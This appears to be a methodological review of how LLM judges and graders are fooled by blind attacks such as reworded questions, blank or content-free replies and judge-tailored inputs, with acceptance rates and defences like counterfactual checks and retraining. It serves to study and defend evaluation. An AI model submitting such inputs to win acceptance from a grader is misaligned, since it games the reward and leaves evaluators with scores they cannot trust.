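Liu and colleagues study what they call *blind attacks*, in which the attacker sees the question but not the reference answer. They consider this the realistic case, because anyone who knew the true answer could simply submit it. Formally, a strategy φ turns a question q into a candidate answer φ(q). It is a blind attack if, for every question,

verdict(q, φ(q), a) ⊥ a | q, φ(q)

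where a is the true answer and ⊥ means "is independent of". Once the question and the candidate are fixed, changing the reference answer does not change the chance of acceptance.

A guess is also written without the reference, but it isn't a blind attack, because the verdict still depends on the reference. A working judge accepts "Denver" only when the reference is Denver. A reply that the judge always rejects would also meet the definition, but in practice the inputs that matter are those the judge nearly always accepts. The same text can be a blind attack on one model and fail on another.

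One class of blind attack gives the judge instructions. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues found that modern models resist these attacks fairly well, but they did not report figures. They therefore tested a subtler class, in which the attacker rewords the question and submits it as the answer. They used GPT-4o to reword each of their 600 questions. A reworded question contains no answer, so the judge should always reject it.

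| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, of 600 | Reworded questions accepted, of 600 | Attacked false-accept rate | Difference from clean rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 5 | 599 | 99.8% | 99.0 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4 | 589 | 98.2% | 97.5 points |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 575 | 95.8% | 94.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 502 | 523 | 87.2% | 3.5 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13 | 481 | 80.2% | 78.0 points |
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 466 | 77.7% | 67.2 points |
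| GPT-3.5-turbo | 17 | 371 | 61.8% | 59.0 points |

The three judges with the lowest false-accept rates on clean answers have the highest rates under attack. With o1 as the judge, a system that only reworded the questions would have scored 99.8%, higher than the 98.5% for a system that gave the 600 correct answers, because o1 rejected nine of those. GPT-4o-mini also accepted more reworded questions (589) than correct answers (586).

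The rates for the weaker judges vary widely between datasets. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 84 of 100 reworded questions from TriviaQA but only 22 from TruthfulQA. Mistral accepted 37 of 100 on GSM8K, the same number as for ordinary wrong answers, so the attack made no difference there. The rate for o1 was at least 99% on every dataset.

### Why the attacks need their own row

Liu and colleagues count reworded questions as wrong answers in their summary of precision, recall and F1, since a reworded question is not a correct answer and the judge has only two possible verdicts. They also publish the attack counts separately, so readers can see how combining the two groups affects these scores.

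Of the 600 wrong answers, o1 rejected 595, for a specificity of 99.2%. It rejected only one of the 600 attacks, or 0.2%. Pooling the two sets gives 596 rejections among 1,200 inputs, for a specificity of 49.7%. A judge that guessed at random would get about the same result, so the pooled figure obscures how differently o1 treated the two types of input.

The pooled figure also depends on how many attacks the researcher chose to include. If attacks make up a share w of the pooled row, and A is the attacked false-accept rate,

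pooled specificity = (1 − w) × (1 − FAR) + w × (1 − A)

The next table keeps the 600 wrong answers and varies the number of attacks, assuming that each judge accepts them at its measured rate.

| Attacks added to 600 wrong answers | Pooled specificity, o1 | Pooled specificity, GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | 97.2% |
| 60 | 90.2% | 91.8% |
| 600 | 49.7% | 67.7% |
| 1,800 | 24.9% | 52.9% |

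With no attacks, o1 has higher specificity than GPT-3.5-turbo, but 60 attacks are enough to put GPT-3.5-turbo ahead. The judges themselves are unchanged, so the ranking depends on the number of attacks, which the researcher picks, usually for convenience.

Pooled rates cause larger errors when they are used to correct a score. Suppose o1 accepts 70% of the answers from a system that does not attack the judge. With the clean error rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula estimates the system's true accuracy at 70.8%. With the pooled false-accept rate of 50.3%, the estimate falls to 40.8%, because the formula corrects for false accepts caused by an attack that the system never used.

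A confusion matrix for this kind of test should therefore have three rows, for correct answers, wrong answers and attacks. If a study uses several classes of attack, each class needs its own row for the same reason.

### The same questions in every condition

Three rows still leave something out. Many attacks add text to an answer instead of replacing it, and the answer underneath may be correct. An attacker who doesn't know which answers are right may add the text to all of them. The full design therefore has four conditions for each question:

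| | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | The correct answer alone | The same correct answer with the attack text added |
| Wrong answer | The wrong answer alone | The same wrong answer with the attack text added |

The clean column gives the ordinary false-reject rate, false-accept rate and Youden's J, and the attacked column gives the same three measures under attack.

Three hypothetical judges show why the attacked correct answers are needed. In the clean condition, each accepts 98% of the correct answers and 2% of the wrong ones, so each has a clean J of 0.96.

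| Effect of the attack text on the judge | Attacked correct answers accepted | Attacked wrong answers accepted | J under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| It accepts almost everything | 99% | 90% | 0.09 |
| It guesses | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| It rejects almost everything | 10% | 2% | 0.08 |

The attack makes the judge in the last row almost useless on answers that contain the text, but its false-accept rate stays the same, so a test that used only wrong answers would not reveal the problem. Some honest systems also restate the question before answering it, and a judge that treats restated questions as suspicious would reject their correct answers.

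Liu and colleagues have no attacked correct answers because their attack replaces the answer. The attacked column therefore can't show whether o1 would still distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one if both came with a reworded question. A researcher could test this by adding the reworded question to each of the existing 600 correct and 600 wrong answers.

Their test also lacks a control, such as an unrelated sentence of about the same length that wasn't designed to deceive the judge. If o1 accepted these non-answers too, the problem would be that it accepts anything that isn't a rival answer, and the rewording would be incidental. If it rejected them, it probably accepted the attacks because they resemble the question. For attacks that add text to an answer, the control is a neutral addition of similar length. Even neutral-looking changes may have an effect. *Style Over Substance* (2026)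 reports that wrappers that leave the content unchanged can flip the verdicts of safety judges.

Everything except the input should stay fixed between conditions, including the questions, references, prompt, model version and voting rule. *The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of defences for the memory of LLM agents, uses one frozen judge and prompt throughout, so that judge errors unrelated to the condition cancel when the researchers subtract one result from another. A test of the judge itself measures the errors that remain after this subtraction.

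*Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (2026) uses a paired design to study a defender who tries to mislead an attacker's judge. Each of 500 prompts has a truly malicious response and a decoy that the judge might mistake for one. Six judge configurations each graded every response ten times, and the researchers estimated the false-negative rate from the malicious responses and the false-positive rate from the decoys. Although each configuration gave 5,000 verdicts per response type, the sample size for a confidence interval is still 500 prompts.

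### Measuring the change

The simplest measure of an attack's effect is the attacked false-accept rate minus the clean one. For o1 this is 99.8% − 0.8%, or 99.0 percentage points, which means that a system that replaced 100 wrong answers with reworded questions would gain about 99 acceptances.

Ratios are less useful than differences here, because good judges have clean rates close to zero. The attacked rate is about 120 times the clean rate for o1, 147 times for GPT-4o-mini and 82 times for GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini has the largest ratio mainly because it accepted four clean wrong answers and o1 accepted five. One more clean error would have cut GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 147 to 118, but its difference only from 97.5 points to 97.3. The ratio is undefined when the clean rate is zero, as it is for o1 on HotpotQA, SQuAD and StrategyQA, where o1 accepted all of the attacks.

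The difference can be misleading because it can't be large when the clean rate is already high. Llama 3.1 8B isn't robust, but its difference is only 3.5 points, the smallest of the seven, because it accepted 84% of the wrong answers without any attack. A report should therefore give both rates as well as the difference.

Because each question supplies one wrong answer and one attack, the verdicts come in pairs, and McNemar's test can use them. Earlier it served to compare two judges on the same answers. Here it compares one judge's verdicts in two conditions. In this invented example, a judge grades a wrong answer and an attack for each of 100 questions:

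| | Attack accepted | Attack rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer accepted | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| Wrong answer rejected | 9 | 78 | 87 |
| Total | 21 | 79 | 100 |

The clean false-accept rate is 13% and the attacked rate is 21%, a difference of 8 points. In 90 of the 100 pairs the judge gave the same verdict twice, and these pairs carry no information about which condition is worse. The other ten split nine to one. If the attack made no difference, each of the ten would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as nine to one, in either direction, is

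2 × (1 + 10) / 2¹⁰ = 22 / 1,024, or about 2.1%

So the attack probably has a real effect. A researcher who ignored the pairing and treated 13 of 100 and 21 of 100 as results from unrelated questions would get a p-value of about 0.13 from the usual test, and might conclude that the attack had no effect. Pairing helps because some questions lead the judge to accept almost any answer, which adds the same amount to both rates.

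The test gives no idea of the size of the effect, so an interval for the difference should accompany it. With b pairs in which the judge accepted only the attack, c in which it accepted only the wrong answer, and n pairs in total, the standard error is approximately

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

In the example, the standard error is 3.1 points, which gives a 95% interval from about 2 to 14 points. The formula uses a normal approximation, which is unreliable when b + c is small or the difference is close to 100 points. If each question has several attacks, the pairs are not independent, so resampling whole questions works better.

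Liu and colleagues publish totals for each row but not the four paired counts. This hardly matters for o1, which rejected only one attack. It can have accepted the wrong answer and rejected the attack on at most one question, and it did the opposite on at least 594. For Llama 3.1 8B, the paired counts would show whether chance could easily explain its 21 extra acceptances, but the totals don't. The 21 could come from a split of 21 to 0, which chance would almost never produce, or of 98 to 77, which chance would produce more than 10% of the time.

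### A possible explanation in the prompt

The difference for o1 may come more from the wording of the grading prompt than from a general weakness in the judge. This is a stronger reason to doubt the result than statistical uncertainty, because the difference is very large.

Under Liu and colleagues' ambiguous prompt, the judge should output 1 if the input "aligns with the question" and 0 if it states a different answer from the true one. A reworded question aligns with the question and states no answer, so a judge that followed both instructions literally would output 1 every time, and o1 did so 599 times out of 600.

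This is an inference that Liu and colleagues did not test, and they acknowledge using only one standard prompt. They suggest that GPT-3.5-turbo accepted fewer attacks because its more limited grasp of language makes it less susceptible to subtle changes of meaning. A weaker model might also be worse at following the instruction, which would produce the same pattern. o1 accepted reworded questions slightly more often than correct answers, which also fits the literal reading, although a difference of eight acceptances out of 600 is small.

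Thakur and colleagues ran a similar test with their simpler prompt, which has no such loophole. They replaced the real responses with dummy answers that were the same for every question or followed a fixed rule. The three wrong dummy answers were "Yes", "Sure" and a repetition of the question.

Thakur and colleagues found that their judges generally rejected dummy answers that repeated the question, but accepted "Yes" and "Sure" more often. Llama 2 70B in particular accepted a significant number of dummy answers, although it agreed with people fairly well on real ones. The paper shows these results only in a chart, without exact rates.

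Liu and colleagues' results differ sharply from Thakur and colleagues', although both studies used TriviaQA. In Liu and colleagues' test, each of the seven judges accepted at least 84 of the 100 reworded TriviaQA questions. The type of question is therefore unlikely to explain the contrast. The prompt is a plausible cause, but the studies also differed in other ways. Thakur and colleagues repeated the question, while Liu and colleagues reworded it, and a repetition may be easier to recognise. The studies also used different judges, and Thakur and colleagues didn't include GPT-4o or o1.

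Prompts also had a large effect in a test of 15 attack methods on 12 models, described in the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). The choice of prompt template alone shifted robustness by up to 40 percentage points, though this is well short of the 99-point gap for o1. A contradictory or loosely worded instruction might do more harm than the ordinary variation between templates.

A simple direct test would be to give the same 600 reworded questions to the same judges, with an instruction to output 1 only if the input states an answer that means the same as the reference. If o1's attacked false-accept rate fell to a few per cent, the prompt would be the main cause of the high rate. If it stayed high, the judges would have a more serious problem. Until someone runs that test, the 99.8% is best read as the rate for o1 with this prompt.

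Thakur and colleagues have a different explanation for the "Yes" and "Sure" results, which they present as a hypothesis that needs more research. If an answer names the wrong author of a book, the judge can compare that name with the one in the reference, but if the answer has nothing to do with the question, the judge may fail to identify which text it should evaluate and perhaps grade one of the references instead. It would then return "correct" because the reference is correct.

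### Replies with no content

Zhao and colleagues give the most detailed figures on replies that contain no answer. They tested ten short inputs on five datasets. Four were a blank or a single punctuation mark, and six were generic phrases that introduce a solution, in several languages.

Their prompt for general-purpose judges was much stricter than the one Liu and colleagues used. The judge had to compare only the final answer with the reference and output NO if the solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. A reply that consists of a colon is surely incomplete, so a judge that accepts it isn't following its instructions. The explanation for o1's acceptance of reworded questions therefore doesn't apply here.

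The next table shows how often four judges accepted these inputs on three of the datasets. Multi-subject RLVR is a set of factual and commonsense questions from many fields, and MATH contains secondary-school competition problems. "Average" is the mean acceptance rate over the ten inputs, and "worst" is the rate for the input that the judge accepted most often. The second column gives each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a set of ordinary answers with human labels.

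| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Multi-subject RLVR: average, worst | GSM8K: average, worst | MATH: average, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 51.4%, 70.5% | 87.6%, 90.9% | 78.7%, 88.6% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 10.4%, 28.9% | 21.5%, 53.6% | 17.5%, 42.6% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 0.9%, 3.4% | 17.6%, 37.3% | 6.3%, 15.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 0.7%, 4.1% | 4.7%, 15.0% | 25.6%, 57.7% |

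The four judges' accuracies on ordinary answers are within 1.6 points of one another, but their average error rates on content-free replies to the multi-subject questions range from 0.7% to 51.4%. Someone choosing between Qwen2.5-72B and Claude 4 by accuracy on ordinary answers would have had almost no warning of how much the judges differ on content-free replies.

A judge that accepts few content-free replies on one dataset may accept many on another. Claude 4 accepted almost none on the multi-subject questions but a quarter of them on MATH, more than GPT-4o did. These models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and many researchers have since replaced them. A newer judge needs its own test on the kind of question it will grade.

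The results for o1 also help to interpret its 99.8%. On GSM8K, it accepted 99 of 100 reworded questions in Liu and colleagues' test, but here it accepted the most successful content-free reply only 37.3% of the time. The inputs and prompts both differ, so the comparison can't separate their effects, but it does show that o1 rejects some inputs that lack an answer.

### Why the average and the worst case are both needed

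The average acceptance rate depends on which inputs the researcher includes. On the multi-subject questions, GPT-4o accepted the four blank or punctuation inputs 4.1% of the time on average and the six openings 14.5% of the time. The published average of 10.4% covers both classes. Adding ten inputs that never work would halve it without making the judge any safer.

The worst case is more relevant than the average against a deliberate attacker, who has no reason to use an input that usually fails. The same applies to a model in training. For GPT-4o, the worst case is almost three times the average.

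However, the average acceptance rate across the ten inputs shows how widespread the weakness is, which the worst case alone can't. Qwen2.5-72B accepted most of the ten at least a third of the time on the multi-subject questions, so an accidental fragment, such as a reply cut off after its opening words, has a good chance of being accepted. GPT-4o accepted five of the ten less than 5% of the time. This difference matters when content-free replies come from software faults rather than an attacker.

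The worst-case rate is also likely to be somewhat too high, because chance helps determine which of the ten measured rates is highest. With 6,000 multi-subject questions, this bias is negligible, since the standard error of a rate near 70% is only about 0.6 points. With 100 questions, the standard error would be 4.6 points. In a small study, the researcher should pick the worst input using half of the questions and report its rate on the other half.

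In another respect, the worst case is too low because it covers only the inputs that someone tried. Using thousands of questions doesn't make up for testing only ten texts. *The Price of Safety* shows one way to disclose this kind of repetition. Its 108 hand-labelled answers contain only 23 different texts, so it reports agreement both per answer (91 of 108) and per text (20 of 23).

Zhao and colleagues searched for more inputs similar to the English openings and tested six of them on GPT-4o. The judge accepted the most successful one 50.0% of the time on GSM8K, compared with 53.6% for the most successful of the original ten. None of the six exceeded the highest original acceptance rate on any dataset. This is mildly reassuring about inputs of the same class, but six is a small sample, and the test provides no evidence about other classes.

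The most successful input also differs between judges. On MATH, the worst case for Claude 4 was a blank reply, which it accepted 57.7% of the time, while for GPT-4o it was one of the openings. The blank reply can also stand in for the harmless control that Liu and colleagues lack. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted a blank reply 35.9% of the time and the most successful opening 53.6% of the time, so only about 18 points of that worst case depend on the words.

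Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the judges accepted ordinary wrong answers to the same questions, so their rates for attacked answers can't be turned into paired differences. The VerifyBench accuracies make it unlikely that general leniency alone explains rates near 90%, but it could explain much of a rate of a few per cent.

Zhao and colleagues noticed that Claude 4 sometimes solved the question itself and compared the reference with its own solution, ignoring the reply it was supposed to grade. They suspect that other large models do the same. The judge's solution usually matches the reference, so the verdict is usually YES even when the reply is blank. Thakur and colleagues similarly suggest that a confused judge grades the reference.

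If that is the cause, hiding the question should help, because the judge then has nothing to solve. For Qwen2.5-72B, hiding the question cut the average acceptance rate from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K and from 51.4% to 4.9% on the multi-subject questions. On NaturalReasoning, which has open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation is probably incomplete. Without the question, a judge may also be unable to tell whether two answers are equivalent, so Zhao and colleagues recommend hiding it only for mathematics.

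Larger judges did not consistently accept fewer content-free replies. Among Qwen2.5 models, the smallest accepted the fewest, and it was also a very poor judge of ordinary answers. The acceptance rate rose at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion and rose again at 32 to 72 billion. Letting the judge reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably help either. This lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate on the multi-subject questions from 51.4% to 5.3%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%.

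### Safety judges on attacked outputs

Researchers who test the safety of language models attack a model to make it produce harmful content, then use a judge to decide whether the response is harmful. Most of these attacks target the model and not the judge, but they may change the style of the responses so much that the error rates measured for the judge on clean answers no longer apply.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined this with 6,642 human-labelled responses. (One passage gives 6,442, but the paper's two batches of 2,370 and 4,272 labels add up to 6,642.) The responses came from four open models, given harmful requests either plain or through one of four attack methods. People rated each response from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

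The researchers then drew 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, and compared four safety judges with the human labels. The judges were right only slightly more often than chance. The HarmBench classifier, for example, was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of the time on those of a larger Gemma model. Moving the threshold between "harmful" and "harmless" would not have fixed this. JailJudge scored a harmful response higher than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time on Llama's responses, depending on the attack, where guessing would give 50%.

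Earlier studies had reported high agreement between such judges and people on ordinary test sets. The judges were clearly less reliable on these responses, but it is much less certain how much of the drop comes from the attacks.

To save labelling effort, the researchers had people rate only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. If half of the responses in such a sample are actually harmless, StrongREJECT would be right 50% of the time, however good it was overall, because it called all of them harmful. Any judge that usually agrees with it would also score close to 50%, while a judge whose errors were independent of StrongREJECT's would not be pulled towards that score. The result is therefore good evidence that safety judges share one another's mistakes, but poor evidence about their accuracy on all attacked responses, most of which are plain refusals that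 a judge can easily recognise.

The judges also did badly on responses to plain requests, which involved no attack. The study's contrast between clean and attacked reliability therefore relies on other studies, which used different responses. In a paired version, people would label a random sample of plain and attacked responses to the same requests, including some that StrongREJECT passed.

One of the study's findings applies even if an attack leaves the judge's error rates unchanged. The method called Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts at a request and succeeds if the judge flags any response as harmful. If a judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in N attempts is

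1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

If the judge's false positive rate f is 1%, there is a 63% chance that it will flag at least one of a hundred harmless responses as a successful attack. The researchers corrected for false positives by multiplying each method's reported success rate by the share of flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it.

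## Testing a defence for both kinds of error

A judge that rejected everything would stop every attack, so a low false-accept rate under attack isn't enough to make a defence good. In a milder example from *Checking the Checkers*, AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores mathematics answers, accepted only 2.0% of artificially corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of the correct ones. A test of a defence therefore needs to include correct answers as well as attacks, and to measure both error rates with and without the defence.

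### The counterfactual check

Liu and colleagues test a defence that grades an input twice, first against the true reference and then against a deliberately false one. They call the second grading *counterfactual evaluation*. They have a language model write the false reference in advance, instructing it to produce something unrelated to the true answer, such as "Penguin".

Replacing the reference shouldn't change the verdict on a blind attack, whereas an honest correct answer should pass the first grading and fail the second. For the Olympics question, a judge that works as intended gives these verdicts:

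| Input | Reference "Salt Lake City" | Reference "Penguin" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The 2002 Winter Olympics were held in Salt Lake City." | Accept | Reject | Correct |
| "Denver" | Reject | Not needed | Wrong |
| "In which city were the 2002 Winter Olympics held?" | Accept | Accept | Attack |

The second grading matters only for inputs that pass the first, so the check adds at most one call to the judge per input.

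The check can withdraw an acceptance but never grant one. Let s be the share of first-round acceptances that it withdraws, measured separately for correct answers (s<sub>C</sub>), wrong answers (s<sub>W</sub>) and attacks (s<sub>A</sub>). With A for the attacked false-accept rate, the new rates are:

- new FAR = FAR × (1 − s<sub>W</sub>)
- new A = A × (1 − s<sub>A</sub>)
- new FRR = FRR + (1 − FRR) × s<sub>C</sub>

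The first two cannot rise, and the third cannot fall. A correct answer that the judge rejects in the first round stays rejected. At best, s<sub>A</sub> is 1 and s<sub>C</sub> is 0, and the defence does not reduce accuracy.

### Both rates before and after

The check has three possible outcomes, so the matrix gets a third column. These are GPT-4o's counts:

| | Accepted | Rejected as wrong | Flagged as an attack |
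|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 568 | 13 | 19 |
| Wrong answers | 4 | 594 | 2 |
| Attacks | 2 | 27 | 571 |

A correct answer that the check flags gets no credit, so the false-reject rate is (13 + 19) / 600, or 5.3%. In the bottom row, the second and third columns are both safe outcomes. The system accepted only 2 of the 600 attacks, so the 95.2% that the check flagged understates the protection.

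The next table gives the rates for all seven judges, calculated from the published counts.

| Judge | FRR before | FRR after | FAR before | FAR after | Attacks accepted before, of 600 | Attacks accepted after, of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 599 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.3% | 4.8% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 589 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 2.2% | 5.3% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 575 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.5% | 7.5% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 481 | 15 |
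| GPT-3.5-turbo | 9.8% | 12.7% | 2.8% | 2.5% | 371 | 127 |
| Mistral 7B | 11.0% | 24.3% | 10.5% | 6.7% | 466 | 265 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.7% | 79.8% | 83.7% | 26.3% | 523 | 33 |

For o1, the check stopped 598 of 599 successful attacks and flagged none of the 591 correct answers that had passed the first grading. By the rule of three, it might still flag up to about 0.5% of such answers. Liu and colleagues call the loss of performance minimal, which is fair for o1. GPT-4o's false-reject rate more than doubled but stayed low.

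Mistral's attack row in the published summary lists 265 accepted, 134 rejected and 211 flagged inputs, which adds up to 610. The flagged counts for the six datasets add up to 201, which makes the total 600, so 211 is probably a misprint. The published accuracy and F1 fit a flagged count of 210, perhaps because someone swapped the last two digits of 201. Both tables list 265 accepted attacks, so the false-accept rate under attack is unaffected.

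A smaller oddity is that Llama's rejected correct answers rise from 64 to 104, even though the second grading shouldn't change that number. Llama's occasional empty outputs in the second grading may have been counted as rejections.

### Why the check fails with weak judges

Llama accepted 536 correct answers in the first grading and accepted 375 of them again in the second, although they contradicted the false reference. It hardly used the reference in either grading, so the check could not distinguish these honest answers from blind attacks. After the check, it accepted 121 correct answers and 158 wrong ones, and Youden's J was slightly below zero. Its low attacked false-accept rate of 5.5% is of little use, because the defended judge accepts few inputs of any kind and accepts wrong answers at a slightly higher rate than correct ones.

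GPT-3.5-turbo had the opposite problem. It accepted 371 attacks in the first grading, but 127 of them got past the defence because the model rejected them in the second. Mistral made both mistakes. Liu and colleagues attribute such failures to judges that don't recognise a reworded question or don't follow the instruction to treat the false reference as true.

The judges that Lee and colleagues tested also often failed to treat a false reference as true, especially when the candidate answer agreed with it. In the check, honest correct answers never agree with the false reference, and the judge must reject them. A judge that rejects everything when the reference is strange will do this, but it will also reject attacks in the second grading, so the check will let them through.

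In Lee and colleagues' tests, unrelated replacements generally lowered accuracy more than plausible ones, and "Penguin" is an extreme case of an unrelated reference. Larger models weren't reliably better, but reasoning helped. On SciQ with random replacements, the accuracy of Qwen3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, while that of the version that reasons first fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%. This may be part of why o1, a reasoning model, did so well on the second grading.

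A false reference can also match the true answer by accident, which would make the judge accept an honest answer twice. Liu and colleagues suggest using several false references and combining the verdicts, but they did not test this.

### What the second prompt contributes

The two gradings differ in their instructions as well as their reference. The second prompt includes an instruction to output 1 if the input aligns with the question, "even if rephrased or paraphrased", which is close to a description of the attack being tested. A judge could therefore flag reworded questions because of this instruction, whatever the reference is.

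The check might miss other kinds of attack. A reply of "Solution" isn't a paraphrase of the question, so a judge following the second prompt might reject it, and the check would then count the reply as correct. Liu and colleagues tested only reworded questions. Their mathematical justification assumes that the same evaluation is repeated with a new reference, which would require the same prompt both times.

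The wording may also explain some of the false flags. Honest answers often repeat part of the question, as the sentence about Salt Lake City does, and a judge could mistake this repetition for alignment. Of the 19 correct answers that GPT-4o flagged, 14 came from HotpotQA and SQuAD, where the correct answers are full sentences. But TriviaQA has the same format and produced none, so this can't be the whole explanation.

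Two further runs would separate these effects. One would repeat the first prompt with only the reference changed. The other, as suggested earlier, would grade each answer once with a stricter prompt. If the stricter prompt also stopped the attacks, it would use half the compute and perhaps produce fewer false rejects.

### When the check pays

The check is worthwhile if the errors it prevents cost more than the ones it adds. Suppose a share w of the submissions are attacks and a share θ of the honest ones are correct. Let R be the cost of a false reject divided by the cost of a false accept, and assume that accepting an attack costs the same as accepting an honest wrong answer. Comparing the expected cost with and without the check gives

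w / (1 − w) > [R × θ × (rise in FRR) − (1 − θ) × (fall in FAR)] / (fall in A)

With GPT-4o as the judge, the check would cause about 22 more false rejects and 1.5 fewer false accepts per 1,000 honest submissions, if 700 of them are correct. It would also prevent 0.955 false accepts per attack on average. If the two errors are equally bad, the check is worth using once there are about 22 attacks for every 1,000 honest submissions, or 2.1% of all submissions.

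The table gives this break-even share for 70% correct honest answers and three cost ratios.

| Judge | False accept five times as bad | Equal costs | False reject five times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Any attacks | Any attacks | Any attacks |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.3% | 2.1% | 10.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.9% | 4.3% | 18.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.7% | 4.4% | 19.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.1% | 19.6% | 57.6% |

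Llama is missing because its verdicts with the defence are worse than guessing. The entries for o1 are based on a measured rise of zero. If the check really flagged 0.5% of the correct answers, the break-even share would be about 0.35% with both kinds of error weighted equally.

A laboratory that grades its own models on a private test may face no deliberate attacks, and with GPT-4o the check would then mostly reject good answers. In a public competition, a few per cent of answers could plausibly be attacks. Adding up the harm answer by answer may also understate it there, because one entrant who attacks on every question could win.

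If the verdicts are only used to compute a score, the extra false rejects matter less than they appear to in the table. GPT-4o's expected raw score for an honest system that is right 70% of the time would fall from 68.8% to 66.5% with the check. The Rogan–Gladen formula can correct for this drop if the researcher uses the defended judge's error rates, but that doesn't help a person whose answer was wrongly rejected.

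### Retraining the judge

Other defences also have drawbacks. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a comparison of seven defences. The two most effective were changing how the input is split into tokens and using a language model to detect attacks. The first made judges worse on harmless inputs, and the second required a lot of computation.

Zhao and colleagues changed the judge itself. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on 160,000 graded answers that other researchers had used to train a judge called Multi-sub RM, plus 20,000 new examples that contained no solution. To make the new examples, they had GPT-4o-mini solve problems step by step, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it incorrect. None of the ten content-free replies used for testing appeared in the new examples.

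| Judge | Content-free replies accepted, average | Worst case | κ with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, not retrained | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Multi-sub RM, 7B | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Retrained with added examples, 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |
| Retrained with added examples, 32B | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 |

The ordinary training examples caused most of the fall in the average, though a different prompt may have contributed. The added examples mainly reduced the worst case. The κ values are based on 500 answers, which five of the researchers marked by majority vote. The difference between 0.91 and 0.90 is too small to interpret.

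Cohen's κ doesn't show whether the retrained judges reject more correct answers, and Zhao and colleagues don't report the clean false-reject rate. Readers can still calculate this rate for one test set. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the class sizes for a standard set and a hard one, and Zhao and colleagues report accuracy and macro F1 (the average of the two classes' F1 scores) on both.

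The hard set has 291 correct and 709 wrong answers. The retrained 7B judge's accuracy of 84.40% means 156 errors, and its macro F1 of 80.98% is possible only if 81 of them are false rejects and 75 are false accepts. The same calculation for the other judges gives:

| Judge | Correct answers rejected, of 291 | FRR | Wrong answers accepted, of 709 | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 45.0% | 67 | 9.4% |
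| Multi-sub RM, 7B | 96 | 33.0% | 79 | 11.1% |
| Retrained with added examples, 7B | 81 | 27.8% | 75 | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 131 | 45.0% | 56 | 7.9% |
| Retrained with added examples, 32B | 116 | 39.9% | 16 | 2.3% |

The added examples, all labelled incorrect, might have made the judge stricter, but these results show no sign of that. Unlike the counterfactual check, retraining can lower both error rates. The rates are far higher here than they would be in ordinary use, because Yan and colleagues built the hard set from answers on which five strong judges had split three to two.

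On the standard set, which has 1,000 answers of each kind, the calculation gives only a range for the false-reject rate. The retrained 7B judge made 111 errors, and its macro F1 is consistent with 26 to 85 false rejects, or a rate of 2.6% to 8.5%.

### Hiding the question

Removing the question from the judge's prompt sharply reduced Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of content-free replies in mathematics. It also worked for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, whose average acceptance rate fell from 12.8% to 0.7% on GSM8K and from 15.2% to 2.3% on NaturalReasoning. The worst-case rate on MATH fell less, from 31.0% to 22.2%.

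Zhao and colleagues tested only content-free replies in this experiment, so the effect on the false-reject rate is unknown. It could be large for some questions. If the reference answer to a multiple-choice question is "B" and the candidate writes out the text of option B, a judge that can't see the options has no way to match them. Even in mathematics, a researcher who hides the question from the judge should first have it grade a set of correct answers with and without the question.

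### Attackers who know about the defence

The researchers chose the attack inputs for all of these tests without regard to the defence. An attacker who knows about the defence will look for inputs that get past it, so the measured rates are best treated as lower limits on what a determined attacker could achieve. To get past the counterfactual check, such an attacker needs an input that the judge accepts in the first grading and rejects in the second. GPT-3.5-turbo and Mistral produced many such cases even though the researchers weren't trying to cause them.

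*Checking the Checkers* reports that inputs tailored to a particular judge raised false-accept rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. The review calls this an upper bound, since more realistic versions of the inputs produced rates of 27.5% to 58% on judges based on Llama and at most 23% on those based on Qwen and Gemma. It also cites tests of judges that write out their verdicts. Simple patterns fooled these judges in up to 77.9% of cases, whether or not the judges had been fine-tuned.

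A fair test selects the attack inputs against the complete defended system and counts an attack as successful only if the system's final decision is to accept. As with any worst-case rate, the researcher should select the attacks on one set of questions and report the rate on another. The researcher should also state a limit on the number of attempts. Honest answers don't change in response to the defence, so the clean rows need no new inputs, but the researcher must grade them again if the defence changes.

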